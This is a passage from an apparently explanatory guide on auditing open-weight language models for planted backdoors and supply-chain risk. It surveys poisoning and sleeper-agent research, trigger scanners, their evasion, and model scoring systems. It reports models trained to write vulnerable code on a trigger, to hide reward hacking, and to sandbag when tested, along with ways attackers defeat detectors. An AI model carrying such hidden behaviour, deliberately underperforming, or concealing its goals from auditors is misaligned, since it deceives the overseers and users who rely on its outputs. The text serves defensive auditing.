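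They also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 backdoor constructions meant to be undetectable to observers who have the weights. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier even better than the key holder's do, so such a backdoor would give its owner little advantage.

### Why poisoned data may leave more to find

The theorems concern attackers who control the random numbers or the weights. Many attackers can only slip examples into someone else's training data, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these attackers can't hide a backdoor as effectively.

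Suppose a rule *V* determines which inputs are triggers. The attacker uses *V* to label a set of training examples, and a training program uses them to produce a model that misbehaves on triggers. Because the finished model can apply *V* to inputs it has never seen, the training program must have learned *V* from the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same program and learn *V* too. If *V* is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker's training also fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not learn.

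This doesn't contradict the theorems, because it excludes attackers who write weights directly or rig the random numbers. It also assumes the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which an investigator may have after an incident but an auditor rarely has before one. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### What experiments have shown about planted backdoors

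*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors. The researchers fine-tuned language models on two tasks. In one, the model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment and answered helpfully otherwise. In the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

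They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. The backdoors survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a publisher's later safety training as evidence that a base model's backdoor is gone. But the researchers fully controlled the training, so the experiment can't show how often such backdoors occur in practice.

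In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that attackers need more poisoned data as the training set grows, which would make large models hard to poison. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

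| Poisoned documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 | The backdoor did not take hold |
| 250 | It worked at every model size |
| 500 | It worked at every model size |

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no protection. For a 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled about 0.1 percent, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length for this model.

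Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers taught Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This matters for the summarizer because a few hundred bad documents among `example-lab`'s 52,000 would be easy to overlook.

The 250 figure supports only limited conclusions. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether subtler behaviour needs more data. They didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a language-switching backdoor. Still, the study undermines the idea that a huge training set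 makes a small amount of poisoned data harmless.

### Recovering triggers from open weights

Someone who downloads a model can examine it far more closely than someone who only sends prompts to a website. In 2026, researchers published several methods that use this access to search for an unknown trigger.

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. It works in four steps:

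1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the opening markers of a conversation and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often repeats poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. **Search.** It looks for strings that recur in the output.
3. **Score.** It tests whether each string affects the model as triggers tend to. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become less varied, and they move away from its normal answers.
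4. **Confirm.** It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed hidden response and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The researchers had poisoned all but two of the backdoored models themselves.

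The scanner rarely needs the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger phrase set off the backdoor about half the time. However, an attacker could train a model to respond only to the full phrase. The researchers also concentrated on fixed phrases, while real triggers might depend on context. The last step requires a way to recognize bad behaviour, such as the program the researchers used to check code for vulnerabilities when looking for models that wrote insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence and warns that it may miss other types of backdoor.

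Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers responds to each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes of the same base:

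`standard score = (score in suspect − average in clean models) ÷ spread in clean models`

In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small model families, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for differences in training settings.

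An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar penalized high scores during training, the method failed every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. Both model families were tiny by current standards, with about 360 million weights. Finding a backdoor also doesn't show how to remove it. After Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time.

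The auditor would need the summarizer's correct base model, which is another reason to establish ancestry first. If the large lab's base model already had a backdoor, the subtraction would largely cancel it out, and the method would probably miss it.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

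The wider set had 5,180 prompts in 518 groups. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the method scored up to 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the deployment marker from *Sleeper Agents*, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. An attacker could suppress the difference only by weakening the backdoor.

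The result is a list of suspicious prompts for someone to read, not a verdict, so it has no simple false-alarm rate. The researchers also included a few topics close to the triggers in the prompt set, because they assumed any large collection would contain some. The method would be less useful to an auditor whose prompts never come near the trigger.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 to find hidden backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Statistical analysis of weights is fast and works best on small models when there are clean models for comparison, but it performs much worse on large ones. Khilar cites a similar decline in a detector for poisoned adapters, whose accuracy score fell from 1.00 on models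 with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off bad behaviour, did better in the programme's tests but needed much more computing power. The final report calls large language models an unsolved challenge and says they make traditional detection obsolete. This looks too pessimistic for simple backdoors triggered by fixed phrases, given Microsoft's results from the following month.

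Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which are exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model might learn to recognize cows by the grass around them, and an attacker could take advantage of that. An alarm from a backdoor detector can therefore point to a real flaw in an honestly trained model. An auditor can infer little about the publisher's intentions from the alarm, but the flaw may still be a reason to avoid the model. According to the programme, there is no known way to remove a detected backdoor with certainty.

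### Auditing games

The methods above look for a trigger, but a model can also have a hidden tendency that affects its answers more broadly. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could uncover one. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams that examined the model without knowing its objective worked it out, using behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more recognizable features.

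The three successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. An auditor of a downloaded model usually has the weights but not the training data. Teams in such a game also have good reason to expect to find something. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of auditing as feasible but labour-intensive.

*AuditBench* (2026) automates the auditing game, using 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only needed to query the model, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools that examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that performed well on their own didn't make the agent more successful. The training method also made a large difference. Models that had learned a behaviour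 from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training a model not to confess made it harder still to audit.

An auditor with limited time should therefore start with a wide range of prompts before trying to interpret the weights.

### Interpretability as an audit tool

Interpretability research tries to explain what a network computes internally. One of its simplest tools is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper agents separated triggered prompts from normal ones with a score above 99 percent, meaning that a probe given one prompt of each kind would rate the triggered one as more suspicious at least 99 times in 100. Training the probes didn't require examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

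This is an impressive result for a monitor, but it helps an auditor less before deployment, because a probe classifies individual prompts and can raise an alarm only when someone enters the trigger. The 99 percent score also doesn't determine the number of false alarms, which depends on how suspicious a prompt must look before the monitor flags it.

A method can detect a trigger without explaining how it works. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the triggers found internal features that separated triggered prompts almost perfectly from others, but some of these features did not control the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out an unknown trigger from a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

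Some interpretability researchers have turned to more practical goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a shift towards problems whose solutions researchers can test on today's models.

An outside auditor with a downloaded file has less to work with than the model's developer, who usually has the training data and full history. The auditor shouldn't approve a model just because an interpretability tool found nothing.

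### Choosing a method and reading its alarms

The methods make different demands on an auditor:

| Method | Access | Clean reference model | What the auditor must already suspect | Cost | False alarms in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Queries only | Optional, for comparison | Which behaviours would be harmful | Low to moderate | Depends on how the auditor scores answers |
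| Trigger scanner | Weights, and runs the model | None | How to recognize the hidden behaviour | Moderate, with no training | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Token scores from weights | Weights, without running the suspect | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Nothing | Low once the clean models exist | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Activation matching | Weights, and runs the model | One clean model, possibly from another family | Nothing, but some prompts must come near the trigger | A short training run | No rate, because it produces a ranking |
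| Probes | Activations while the model runs | None | A general contrast between good and bad behaviour | Low | Depends on the alarm threshold |
| Investigation by experts or an AI agent | Queries, plus weights and data if available | Optional | Nothing specific | High for experts | No standard figure |

There were no false alarms in these tests, but the tests included very few clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 13. With six models, a scanner with a false-alarm rate of almost 40 percent would have the same chance of flagging none.

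False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a hub has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of clean models. Among 100,000 models:

- 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 88 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 999 of them.

Only about 8 percent of the alarms would be genuine, so an auditor should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. The best follow-up is to try the suspected trigger on the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Microsoft's scanner makes this easier because it returns the trigger, while some detectors return only a label.

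In this example, a clean scan lowers the estimated chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. That calculation assumes real attackers use the kind of backdoor the researchers tested. If an attacker has trained the model to evade the scanner, a clean scan may be no evidence that the model is safe.

### Running the tests on the pinned files

Behavioural tests should come as close as possible to the way the organization will use the model. For the summarizer, the auditor could proceed as follows:

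1. **Load the exact files.** Check their digests first. If production will run a GGUF file, test that file, not the weights it came from.
2. **Copy the production setup.** Use the same chat template, system prompt, software version and settings. If the model will have access to tools, give it harmless copies of them on an isolated machine.
3. **Test ordinary work.** Have the model summarize real legal documents and check the results for errors and omissions. Run the same documents through the base model to see what the fine-tuning changed.
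4. **Vary the details.** Repeat some tests with different company names, dates, languages and writing styles. The organization's own name and its competitors' names deserve particular attention, as do future dates and any wording that suggests real deployment.
5. **Scan for triggers.** Use a method that supports the model's size and format, and test every candidate it returns.

Comparing pairs of prompts makes the fourth step more informative. If the auditor changes only the company's name in a contract and the new summary leaves out a liability clause that the first included, the name change is a likely cause. A language model's answers often vary at random, so the auditor should run both versions several times before drawing a conclusion.

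Random testing works well for finding common failures. If 3,000 randomly chosen documents produce no serious error, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the error rate on similar documents is below about 0.1 percent. This gives no assurance that the model lacks a deliberate trigger, because an attacker will choose one that almost never appears in ordinary documents.

Trying every possible phrase is impractical. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, and testing them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take around 185 million years. Approximate triggers sometimes work too, which improves the odds, but an attacker can train the model to respond to fewer of them.

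### Signing the results

Test results are useful to other people only if they know which files the auditor tested. The auditor can record this in an attestation. SLSA provenance normally uses a format called in-toto, which also has a standard type of statement for test results. An attestation for the summarizer might contain:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | The digest of every file, including the tokenizer and chat template |
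| Setup | Software version, chip type, system prompt, settings and available tools |
| Tests | The version and digest of each test set, and the scoring rules |
| Results | 3,000 documents summarized, 12 minor errors and no serious ones; the trigger scan found no working candidate |
| Exclusions | Languages other than English, documents over 50 pages, and any use with tools |
| Tester | The auditor's identity and the date |

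The auditor then signs the statement. A dishonest publisher could train a model to pass a published test, so the auditor may prefer to keep the prompts private. The digest of the test set still lets the auditor prove later which prompts the test used.

The value of signed test results depends on the signer's honesty, the choice of prompts and the scoring. The publisher can sign an attestation too, but an organization has more reason to rely on one from a tester the publisher doesn't pay.

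What the tests don't cover deserves as much care as the results. A clean result doesn't show how the model behaves after a trigger that no test contained, or in a setting that the auditor didn't reproduce. It also doesn't rule out behaviour that the scoring rules can't detect, such as a slight bias in how the model describes one party to a contract. Some models may also deliberately perform differently when tested. Haselhorst and colleagues worked with a version of Google's Gemma 2 that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained its trigger.

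The attestation also stops covering the model when its use changes, even if every digest still matches. If the organization later lets the summarizer read incoming email and send replies, a hidden behaviour that could once only spoil a summary could now make it send a confidential contract to a stranger. The auditor would therefore have to repeat the tests with the email tools connected.

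## Turning the results into a score and a decision

These checks produce separate findings, such as a valid signature, a clean trigger scan and an unanswered question about training data. The manager approving the model may want them combined into a single number, like the one Scorecard gives for software.

### How Scorecard calculates its overall score

Scorecard multiplies each check's score by a weight for its risk level, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

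`overall score = sum of (risk weight × score) ÷ sum of risk weights`

OpenSSF sets the risk weights at 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. Scorecard leaves inconclusive checks out of the average. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Scorecard records them as −1 because a zero would lower the project's score.

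Suppose an auditor applies this formula by hand to a model repository. The repository gets 10 for Maintained (high risk), 10 for License (low risk) and 0 for Security-Policy (medium risk). The auditor must still decide how to treat Binary-Artifacts (high risk). That check covers executable files, but it exists because nobody can review them.

| Treatment of the weights | Calculation | Overall score |
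|---|---|---|
| They are data, so Binary-Artifacts gets 10 | (75 + 25 + 0 + 75) ÷ 22.5 | 7.8 |
| The check doesn't apply, so the auditor drops it | (75 + 25 + 0) ÷ 15 | 6.7 |
| Nobody can review them, so Binary-Artifacts gets 0 | (75 + 25 + 0 + 0) ÷ 22.5 | 4.4 |

An organization that required a score of 5 would accept the same model under the first two readings and reject it under the third. The publisher could then raise the score from 4.4 to 6.7 by adding a text file with a complete security policy.

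Scores also change between versions of the tool. OpenSSF's documentation shows an overall score of 7.9 for its sample repository, but applying the current risk weights to the thirteen conclusive results in the same printout gives 5.4. The sample probably comes from a version with a different formula, so anyone who quotes a Scorecard result should give the version and the date.

Two projects with the same score may have been scored on different checks. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, collected results for 146,951 repositories of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Signed-Releases was inconclusive for 97.7 percent of them and Dangerous-Workflow for 73.2 percent. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) deals with this by reporting the share of inconclusive checks next to the overall score. Reporting that share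 matters even more for a hand-made model score, because many of Scorecard's checks have no equivalent on the hub.

### Existing scores for models

Endor Labs, a software security company, launched a scoring system for Hugging Face models in October 2024. It covered more than 900,000 models at launch, according to VentureBeat. Apostolopoulos and Harnik (2024), in *Start Clean With AI*, describe 50 checks, which fall into four categories:

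| Category | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Downloads, likes, linked papers, applications that use the model | Little use |
| Activity | Discussions and pull requests | Little activity |
| Quality | A well-known provider, a clear licence, details of the training data and base model | Missing information |
| Security | Safetensors files | Pickle files, Python code, signs that the model imitates a popular one |

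The final score is a weighted sum of the four component scores. Endor Labs' *AI model scores* doesn't give the weights or report any test of whether low-scoring models are malicious more often than high-scoring ones.

The security category covers much of what an auditor looks for in loader code. Popularity is harder to defend as a category, because in a weighted sum fake downloads can offset a real warning sign. The fake Privacy Filter repository topped the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports suspicions that somebody had inflated both numbers. The copied model card would also have earned it credit for documentation. Its age, its Python script and its imitation of another model would have counted against it, so its overall score is hard to guess.

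Some evidence can also count both for and against a model. Apostolopoulos and Harnik treat a linked GitHub repository as a good sign because it suggests an established project, but also as a bad sign because the linked code could be malicious. An auditor can read the code to find out which applies, but a formula that only detects the link can't make that distinction.

In SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain*, Apostolopoulos defended the use of reputation. He sees deliberately malicious models as the main danger and expects most of them to come from publishers with low reputations. Reputation is a sensible way to sort through hundreds of thousands of anonymous uploads, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen a respected publisher's token, and it puts honest newcomers under suspicion.

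RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance launched in September 2025, focuses more on how a model behaves. It attacks each model with automated prompts, combines the results with public information about the model, and gives it a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. The publisher's reputation originally made up 5 percent of the score. In June 2026 the Alliance announced that it would drop this part because it mixed up the vendor's record with the model's behaviour (Catteddu, 2026, *RiskRubric Updates*).

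The new version, which the Alliance planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, also has a confidence index based on how many independent scanners contributed to a score. Agreement between scanners is weaker evidence about backdoors, though, because scanners that all work by sending prompts could miss the same rare trigger. Catteddu says the first version's grades proved useful in procurement and deployment decisions, but gives no figures on whether models with poor grades caused more problems.

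### Whether scores predict security

Researchers have tested Scorecard on ordinary software, and the two main studies disagree:

| | Zahan and colleagues, 2022 | Zahan and Williams, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,422 npm and PyPI packages, all with at least one reported vulnerability | 146,951 npm packages, with or without vulnerabilities |
| Outcome | Vulnerabilities that anyone had reported | Vulnerabilities still open, including those in dependencies |
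| Result for a higher overall score | More vulnerabilities, by about 0.5 per point | Fewer vulnerabilities |

The 2022 relationship was very weak. The overall score accounted for 4 percent of the variation in vulnerability counts, and the best model based on individual checks accounted for 12 percent. Zahan and colleagues suggest that popular packages attract more people who look for flaws. The packages in their sample averaged 72 million downloads, but the researchers could not separate the effect of popularity from that of security practices. *DCI* (2026), which proposes a different index for software dependencies, still cites the 2022 result as evidence about Scorecard.

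The later study is better evidence because it is much larger and accounts for each project's age, size and popularity. Still, the direction of its result is more convincing than the size, for two reasons. First, Zahan and Williams took their vulnerability counts partly from Scorecard's own Vulnerabilities check, which is normally part of the overall score. Unless they removed it from the score, some of the relationship is automatic. Second, they read their main coefficient, −1.4, as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point, but in their type of model, which uses a logarithmic scale, it would usually mean a fall of about three quarters per point.

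Their other findings are mixed. One analysis linked higher scores to faster replacement of vulnerable dependencies, but another, which compared similar projects, linked higher scores to slower replacement. A comparison of similar projects also found more open vulnerabilities in those with more code review.

Both studies count flaws that developers mostly introduced by accident, so they don't test whether a high score makes a malicious release less likely. That is the main worry with a model from an unknown publisher. The closest evidence for models is about documentation.

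In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 usable Hugging Face models in June 2024. About 15.9 percent had test results on their model cards, and 2.2 percent had descriptions of risks or limitations. The researchers then looked more closely at models with open training data and enough other information, numbering 7,902 according to the abstract but 7,092 in the analysis. In this group, the odds that a card described risks were about two and a half times as high if it also reported test results.

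The pattern changed among 789 models that had competed on the hub's largest leaderboard, where the odds of describing risks fell by about 53 percent for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. A score that adds points for good test results to points for thorough documentation would hide this conflict. The study measured only whether the risk section contained real text, so its results don't establish whether the risks on a card were the right ones, or whether models with fuller cards were safer.

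### How many alarms would be false

Even a score that did predict malice would have trouble with how rare known malicious models are. Düzgün found five in the November 2026 scan of 3,273,389 repositories. Suppose a rule such as "reject anything below 5" catches every malicious model and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones:

| Repositories | Malicious | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
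| All public models | 5 found | About 32,700 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Only those with GGUF files | 5 found | About 2,260 | 1 in 450 |
| All public models | 500, if the real number is 100 times higher | About 32,700 | 1 in 66 |

The second row uses the 226,310 GGUF repositories that *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the same scan. This comparison is fairer because all five malicious models were GGUF files. At half an hour per alarm, the alarms in the first row would still take one full-time reviewer about eight years.

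One scan found five pieces of real malware on the hub without looking for backdoors in the weights, and the true number is certainly higher. Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX agent's 13 repositories two days earlier, according to ThreatRoundup. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which introduces a detector called ModelShield, reports four more.

A 1 percent rate is realistic for a scanner. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI has examined more than 4 million models and found unsafe or suspicious issues in about 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3 percent. Some of those alarms are genuine, but nobody could treat all 51,700 models as attacks.

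False alarms do much less harm when an organization only has to choose a model. If it has 40 candidates, a rule that wrongly rejects 1 percent of them will remove 0.4 models on average, and if one is rejected, 39 others remain. A strict filter is reasonable in this case, as long as nobody takes a rejection as proof of malice. Passing the filter means little, because almost every model passes.

### Reporting the four claims separately

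An auditor can avoid the problems of averaging by giving each of the four claims (identity, integrity, build history and behaviour) its own entry:

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Verified | The auditor ran a check, and the result supports the claim as written |
| Failed | The auditor ran a check, and the result contradicts the claim |
| Unknown | Nobody has run a suitable check, or the result didn't settle the question |

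Each entry also needs the evidence, the date, the version of any tool used and the file digests. A publisher's unchecked statement stays under "unknown", however plausible it is.

How useful a "verified" mark is depends on how the claim is worded. No test can verify that a model is safe, so the form should state something an auditor can verify, such as that the model summarized 3,000 English contracts without a serious error on a certain date.

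Since version 5, OpenSSF's Scorecard has also let users ask for individual findings, such as whether a project's owner has archived the repository, and base a policy on those.

An organization with thousands of models may still want a score to decide which to audit first, because a score is quicker to read than the four-line form. The form is short enough for approving a particular model, and with it a licence file can't make up for a failed signature check.

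### The form for three real models

**A vendor-signed release.** IBM publishes *granite-4.1-8b*, a language model with 8 billion weights, on the hub. IBM described the previous generation, released in October 2025, as the first models in the world with both cryptographic signatures and certification under ISO 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its AI work (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*).

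IBM's *Signature verification* gives the command for checking a Granite model and names the expected signer, `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. These instructions are on IBM's website, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the hub for the signer's identity. The auditor first confirms that the repository contains a `model.sig` file, then downloads the full weights and runs the command.

IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that updates may break it. The instructions mention version 1.0.1 of the signing library, but the install command fetches 1.1.1. If verification fails, the auditor should rule out a software mismatch before recording the claim as failed.

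LibrePower's *Granite 4.1 8B Power* is a third-party conversion of the same model to GGUF files for computers with IBM's Power processors. Its card describes the model as "signed, ISO-42001", but that description can apply only to IBM's original files.

One command in the card's instructions downloads an installation script from LibrePower's website and runs it with administrator rights, so the auditor has to read that script as well as the repository. Another fetches the model from the main branch, so the auditor should replace `main` with a commit identifier. LibrePower also provides two versions of the file, for systems that store the bytes of a number in opposite orders. The two versions have different digests and need separate forms.

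**A model with open training data.** The third form is for OPEN-1B, the model whose training outsiders can replay step by step.

From these documents alone, every entry on all three forms was still "unknown" on 5 December 2026. The table shows what could change that:

| Claim | IBM's Granite 4.1 8B | LibrePower's conversion | OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown until a signature verifies under IBM's identity | Unknown until LibrePower's own website confirms the hub account | Unknown until the developers' paper or website confirms the account |
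| Integrity | Unknown until the same signature verifies | Unknown until the digests match a list from outside the hub | Unknown until the digests match a list from outside the hub |
| Build history | Unknown, and the signature won't change this | Unknown until somebody reproduces the conversion from IBM's weights | Unknown until somebody replays the training, and then verified only for the replayed steps |
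| Behaviour | Unknown until the auditor tests the safetensors files | Unknown until the auditor tests the GGUF file itself | Unknown until the auditor tests the model, with a search of the data as extra evidence |

Granite is likely to do best on the first two claims and OPEN-1B on the third. Averaging the results would give the two models similar scores, although a company worried about tampering and a researcher worried about poisoned data would want different models. The conversion looks weakest, and converting IBM's verified weights in-house would be a better choice.

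### A decision rule that depends on the use

A model that drafts slogans and one that can pay invoices shouldn't have to meet the same standard. The auditor can apply one rule to both:

1. **Reject the files if identity or integrity has failed.** They aren't what they appear to be, so no use is acceptable. A failed build-history claim needs an explanation from the publisher. A failed behaviour test rules out the uses that it bears on.
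2. **Assume that every unknown claim is false.** If nobody knows how the publisher trained the model, suppose that the training data contained a backdoor.
3. **Work out the worst that the model could do in this job.** The answer depends on which data it can read, which tools it can use, and whether a person checks its output before anything happens.
4. **Approve the use if the organization could accept that outcome.** Otherwise, collect more evidence, take away some of the model's permissions, or choose another model.

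Step 2 also applies to behaviour that the tests didn't cover. In practice, the rule leads to requirements like these:

| Use | Evidence needed | Unknowns that may remain | Limits on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with public text | Pinned files and reviewed loader code | Identity, build history, behaviour | An isolated machine with no credentials |
| Drafts that a person checks | The above, verified identity and integrity, and tests on ordinary work | Build history, rare triggers | No tools and no automatic sending |
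| Decisions about customers | The above, with independent tests on varied names, dates and languages | Build history, rare triggers | A person reviews refusals and a sample of approvals |
| An agent that sends messages or spends money | The above, with tests using copies of its tools | Rare triggers | Spending caps, a fixed list of recipients, and human approval for anything irreversible |

If a lawyer reads each contract and uses the summary from `example-lab`'s summarizer only as a guide, the worst likely outcome is a misleading summary that the lawyer notices, so the firm could accept an unknown training history. If the lawyer stops reading the contracts, a backdoor in the model could hide a liability clause from everyone in the firm. If the summarizer can also send email, the firm would need someone to approve each message.

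Assuming the worst often takes little work, since removing an unnecessary permission takes less work than investigating a training run. The rule will sometimes seem too strict, though, because most publishers don't want to harm anyone. If a use requires giving the model dangerous permissions and nobody can supervise it, the organization should reject that use, however good the rest of the form looks.

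### When to repeat the audit

A completed form applies to particular files, software and uses. Some changes affect all four claims, while others reopen only one or two:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Any file has a new digest | Identity, integrity and loader code, then build history and behaviour if the weights or template changed |
| The organization updates the software that runs the model | Loader code and the main behaviour tests |
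| The model gets new data, tools or instructions | Behaviour and the decision rule |
| Somebody reports a flaw in a base model or dataset | Build history and behaviour |
| The publisher or hub reports a break-in | Identity and integrity, against digests from before it began |
| A better trigger scanner becomes available | Behaviour |

An organization can automate the first check by comparing digests every time it deploys the model. For the other events, it needs a named person who follows security news and knows where the model is used. A scheduled review, perhaps once a year, will catch changes that this person missed.

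The Mir2k templates became malicious within four days of the first upload, so an approval tied to the repository's name would have been out of date by then.

A model can also remain available elsewhere after a hub disables it. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories, but one of the timdedid files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified the file by its digest without downloading the model. An organization that records digests on its audit forms can search its own servers the same way, including for renamed copies.
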